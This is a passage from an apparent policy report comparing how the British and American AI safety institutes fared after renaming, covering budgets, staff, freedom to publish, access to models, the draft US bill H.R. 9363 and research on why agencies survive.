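| OTA | Cost, duplication, alleged bias | None | $21.3m in 1995, then $3.6m to close | Ended; audit office later did some of it |

Changing a name achieved little by itself. Opponents of the National Biological Survey kept attacking it after it became the National Biological Service, and the alternative medicine centre did not need rescuing. AHCPR is the best case for renaming, but it got its new name after it had met its opponents' main demand. At most, the change helped both sides confirm an agreement they had largely reached.

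Giving up a function did more to protect agencies than changing a name, because it gave opponents something they wanted. AHCPR stopped issuing clinical guidelines and the CDC mostly stopped funding gun research, and both kept the rest of their work. An agency can make this trade only if it has several functions and its opponents object to one in particular. The lost function can also matter more than its share of the budget. Guidelines took up 3% of AHCPR's money, but they were the part of its work that doctors and patients were most likely to see.

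An agency can lose the freedom to publish but keep its name, money and staff, which makes the damage harder for outsiders to detect. Astin's bureau risked losing its director to defend a result it had already announced. AHRQ delayed its advice on prostate tests but gained no obvious protection, since the House subcommittee still tried to abolish it. The CDC avoided conflict earlier, by not funding studies whose results might anger Congress, and so had fewer findings to publish.

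Britain's institute changed one word of its name and gave up its work on bias, but still publishes many of its results. The American centre changed its name and dropped some tasks in 2025, then lost much of its freedom to publish about American models in 2026. The earlier cases are a better guide to the American centre than to the British institute, because Congress can withhold money from an agency that the president supports, or fund one that he wants to close. A British government with a majority in Parliament controls both an agency's budget and its instructions.

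When an AI safety institute goes quiet, the loss is also harder to make up for than the older cases suggest. Medical societies could write their own guidelines when AHCPR stopped, and universities could study guns with other funding. Outsiders seldom have such an alternative when the American centre withholds its results on an unreleased model.

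## Does the name explain which institutes kept their money, staff and independence?

Britain and the United States both took "safety" out of their institutes' names in the first half of 2025. By the end of 2026, UK AISI had several times the American centre's money and staff, and was still publishing results on new American models. The American centre had lost two directors in a year and published no such results. Since both institutes changed their names in this way, the change alone can't explain why they fared so differently.

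The table compares them with South Korea's AI safety institute, which is written into law, and the EU AI Office, which enforces a law but never had "safety" in its name.

| | UK AISI | American centre | Korea AI Safety Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £60m planned for 2026/27 | Up to $10m for fiscal 2026, plus about $5m from a loan | Part of 27.4bn won planned for AI safety and trust in 2027 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
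| Staff | More than three times the American centre's (July 2026) | Less than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) | Six people who test models (2026) | More than 125 (2025) |
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision | Commerce Secretary's decision | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Commission decision and AI Act, both 2024 |
| Leaders | Interim director from September 2025, then Henry de Zoete | Directors left in February 2025, April 2026 and July 2026; acting head since | Kim Myung-joo since November 2024 | Lucilla Sioli took over in June 2024 |
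| Freedom to publish | Reports on American models, without sensitive details (December 2026) | Reports on Chinese models and testing methods, but not on individual American models (since June 2026) | Publishes guidance and joint research | Commission decides, within the act's confidentiality rules |
| Access to models | Voluntary; interrupted for 17 days in autumn 2026 | Voluntary | Rarely before release (2026) | Commission can demand it (since August 2026) |
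| Influence on decisions | Reports faults to developers and advises ministers | Judged Anthropic's repairs in June 2026, but had little say in the decision to block its models | Passes faults to companies | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### How large is the gap in money?

Two press comparisons of the American and British budgets roughly agree about Britain and differ mainly about the United States. In the November 2026 story that ABC News ran, the Associated Press put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of Britain's, which implies about $80 million for Britain. In July Transformer had counted about $15 million for the American centre and "almost six times" as much for Britain, or a little under $90 million.

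The extra $5 million in Transformer's figure is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. Agencies normally have to repay such loans, so the Associated Press figure is a better guide to the centre's lasting income, while Transformer's better reflects what it could spend in 2026.

The official British figures fit both comparisons. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), planned to give UK AISI £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the four years after that. The table converts these sums at $1.33 to the pound, the rate at which £60 million equals the $80 million that the Associated Press comparison implies.

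| American figure | British figure | Britain's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10m, without the loan | £60m (2026/27), or $80m | 8.0 |
| $10m, without the loan | £66m (2025/26), or $88m | 8.8 |
| $15m, with half the loan | £60m (2026/27), or $80m | 5.3 |
| $15m, with half the loan | £66m (2025/26), or $88m | 5.9 |

The Associated Press probably used the British budget for 2026/27, and Transformer probably used the 2025/26 budget. The match isn't exact, because the two countries' financial years start six months apart and DSIT warned that its actual spending might differ from its plans.

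Neither institute gained money by dropping "safety". Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million for the American institute in March 2024, before its name changed. Congress again appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Britain's plan cuts UK AISI's budget by 9% between 2025/26 and 2026/27, then holds it at £60 million until 2030, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. DSIT described this as enough to maintain current operations.

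The gap also existed before either renaming, when both institutes were called "AI Safety Institute", so the name can't have caused it. Britain started with a £100 million taskforce, while the American institute began inside an agency that was short of money.

### What does Britain get for its money?

UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, according to Transformer. If Transformer's figures for money and staff are both right, Britain spends somewhat less than twice as much per employee as the US does, though some of the money goes to outside researchers as grants.

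UK AISI also gets more public credit from developers than CAISI does. Transformer found that OpenAI's technical document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. Companies choose which findings to mention, and CAISI may have reported some privately. Transformer also described CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical people in Washington, so their number and working conditions are more likely to explain the difference than their ability.

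UK AISI has also moved closer to the head of government. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished DSIT. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that his government moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganisations take a year, or about three generations of frontier models. The institute's published tests show little sign of such a delay, since it completed its hardest cyber evaluation within five months of the move.

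In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. She had previously been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. On 29 November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote directly to Burnham. His office published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day.

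This gives UK AISI influence, but not legal independence. Burnham could rename it, give it new orders or move it again without asking Parliament. Some of the American centre's staff also moved closer to their head of government in 2026, but they did not regain the freedom to publish that Britain's institute kept.

### Seventeen days without new models

The most serious known threat to UK AISI's work in 2026 came from Washington. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), in late September the White House wanted American agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI could test them, "because they're American companies".

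The Trump administration reversed its request about two weeks later, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. By 10 November UK AISI was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had regained access in practice.

The White House may not have been the only obstacle. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model to UK AISI. Whatever its name, the institute could not compel the company to submit one. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied in Parliament that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them.

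Having "security" in its name did not protect the institute's access to frontier models, and may have made that access easier to interrupt. If these models are important to national security, the government of the country that built them can plausibly claim the right to see them first. But nobody has shown that the White House objected to the name, and the White House could have made the same claim to an AI Safety Institute.

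Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, argue that UK AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest it help British testing firms meet government requirements and develop Inspect, its free software for testing models, into an industry standard. Evaluators in several countries, including the United States, already use Inspect. These changes would give the institute supporters at home who don't depend on American companies' goodwill, but ministers would have to widen its mandate, and its budget plan has no obvious room for new duties.

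### A bill with another new name

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, might give the American centre a firmer legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with three other Republicans and one Democrat. It would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, which would restore the abbreviation CAISI. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a full replacement text, uses the new name everywhere except in the table of contents, which mistakenly lists the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

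Obernolte had led a similar bill in 2024. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) gives its purpose as American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) states almost the same purpose but omits those three qualities, and the replacement text doesn't use the word "safety" at all.

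Most duties in the replacement text concern security. The centre would look for ways to stop attackers from stealing models, tampering with them or bypassing their refusals. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers to test for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It would also assess AI systems from China and other adversaries. But the text also mentions reliability and research on how models work, which would allow some engineering that people once called safety.

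Several provisions address problems the centre had in 2026:

- It could run classified evaluations, which Howard Lutnick's mandate had left out, as well as unclassified ones.
- The White House would have to include its director in any discussions between agencies about AI policy.
- The director could publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", but would need a company's consent to reveal information the company had supplied.
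- It could exchange staff and information with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries.

These provisions would not make the centre fully independent. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the bill gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Publication would remain optional, so a president could prevent it by having the secretary choose a director willing to withhold findings. The bill also gives the centre no power to regulate, and it bars any government from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer supplied to the centre.

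The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's current appropriation but a quarter of the planned budget of Britain's institute. That figure is a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The law establishing the centre would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient". When the House Science Committee considered the bill on 25 June 2026, he offered an amendment for $100 million a year, which would have given the centre more money than Britain's institute. He then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a larger sum but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

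Transformer gave a more procedural explanation, reporting that House rules barred the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriators and that supporters had to abandon amendments before formally introducing them. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* contradicts the second claim, since it lists the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn. The ceiling could still explain why Obernolte gave up.

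He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit of 15 on technical experts the centre could hire outside the usual rules on appointments and pay. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on repaying loans. But the committee accepted a proposal from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, to have the centre track progress in AI that does AI research by itself. That subject matters to people worried about loss of control, though the bill doesn't use that phrase.

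The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. In August the bill tracker Modern Action still listed that vote as the latest action. As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law, and no vote by the full House is known to have taken place. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What does research on agencies predict?

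Political scientists used to think that government agencies hardly ever closed. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that 148 of 175 American federal organisations from 1923 still existed half a century later. But he compared only two dates, so he missed agencies that opened and closed in between.

David Lewis corrected for this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He followed federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the government had ended 62% of them. His statistical model estimated an agency's risk of ending at each age, given that it had survived until then. Changes of political control were a major cause, with agencies more likely to end when opponents of their creators came to power.

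By this measure the American institute was in real danger in January 2025, because a Democratic administration had created it and Republicans now controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. Its survival doesn't contradict Lewis, who estimated probabilities. The centre then kept its appropriation and most of its duties but lost directors and some of its freedom to publish. Lewis's results are less help in explaining these changes, because a study of terminations would record only that the centre still existed.

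Daniel Carpenter's historical work is more useful for explaining influence. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he compared the Post Office and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior from 1862 to 1928. Officials at the first two won the freedom to start their own programmes because they had built reputations for doing things no one else could do, and had supporters in many groups. Officials at Interior mostly failed to do this. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter made a similar argument about the Food and Drug Administration, which gained authority after one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad.

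UK AISI fits Carpenter's account well. Developers credit it with finding faults, the NCSC uses its results, and foreign evaluators use its software. The American centre also had a good reputation among specialists, but Trump passed it over in Order 14409. It seems to matter who holds a good opinion of an agency. The halt on reports also made it harder for the centre to impress anyone new.

Carpenter relied on archives and detailed case studies, so he offers no probability that can be applied to an AI institute. His approach can also become circular if people infer an agency's strong reputation from its success and then use that reputation to explain the success. Companies also had a stronger reason to respect the Food and Drug Administration's judgement than either AI institute can give them, because the agency could keep a drug off the market.

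Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey studied vague goals, a problem closer to the dispute over "safety". *Goal Ambiguity in U.S. Federal Agencies* (2005) measured several kinds of ambiguity at 115 agencies. For example, they counted an agency's goals and targets to judge how unclear its priorities were, and checked how many of its performance measures recorded objective results. In a companion article, they compared such scores with federal employees' answers to a 2000 survey. Employees tended to rate productivity and the quality of work lower where priorities were unclear and results were hard to judge.

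This suggests that an institute told to reduce every harm from AI would struggle to do its job well, and that a narrower mandate might help. Britain's institute narrowed its remit on bias and then performed impressively, but it also took on crime and expanded its work on control and alignment, so it may not have ended up with fewer priorities. The American centre got a narrower list of tasks in 2025 and still ran into trouble, mostly because of decisions made above it. Chun and Rainey's results are correlations between goals and employees' opinions, so they don't show whether vague goals make an agency more likely to lose its money or independence.

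### Which explanation fits best?

Both countries changed governing party, so that alone does not explain the different outcomes. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute Rishi Sunak had founded. Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI order, and his allies associated the American institute with censorship. The outcome seems to depend on whether the new government has built its own policy around rejecting the old one. This helps explain the American centre's weak political position, but not its small budget, which was the same under Biden.

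Hostility to "safety" was part of that rejection, so the word may have harmed the centre before Lutnick removed it from the name. But removing it had limited benefit. NIST had already spared its technical staff in March 2025, three months before the name changed, and the White House still removed Collin Burns and stopped the reports about a year after the change. The 2024 House bill left "safety" out of its title and still did not get through Congress.

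The host department explains more about influence. UK AISI is now part of the prime minister's office, whereas the American centre is part of NIST, which reports to a department whose main purpose is economic growth. Transformer reported that some members of Congress had discussed moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department, which have more experience with weapons or diplomacy. But UK AISI was already larger and better known than the American centre when it was part of a science ministry, so its move in 2026 can't have been the original cause of that difference.

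Legal status can't explain the difference between the two institutes, because neither was created by a law. It may still matter for their future, though South Korea's law has not given its institute regular access to unreleased models. A law may also protect an American agency less than it once did. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence. It proposes a clearinghouse that would assign private auditors to AI companies, so that companies could not choose their own, and pay the auditors from industry fees.

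Money best explains the difference in staff and probably in the amount of testing. It also helps attract talent, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with recruiting leading technical people even though it pays less than the private sector. But a larger budget would not have stopped the White House from dismissing a director or holding back a report. Those events depended on who controlled the American centre, so money and independence need separate explanations.

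Large developers supported the American centre both before and after Lutnick renamed it, but its appropriation did not grow. Developers give up little by supporting an institute that can't regulate, and their endorsements may not have been a high priority for them. Companies influence the British institute mainly by granting it access, which they or their government can withdraw.

Alarming events affected both countries, but their governments responded through different agencies. After Mythos, Britain's institute kept working with the NCSC, while Trump gave the NSA and others roles that CAISI might have had. The Hugging Face break-in then made voluntary testing harder to defend. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

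The break-in also made "safety" more acceptable in Washington. On 19 November, 26 members of the House announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that will promote legislation on AI risks. Seven were Republicans (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The founders said they were concerned about catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security. Whitesides, one of the caucus's three leaders, had voted five months earlier with the rest of the science committee for a bill that left out the word "safety".
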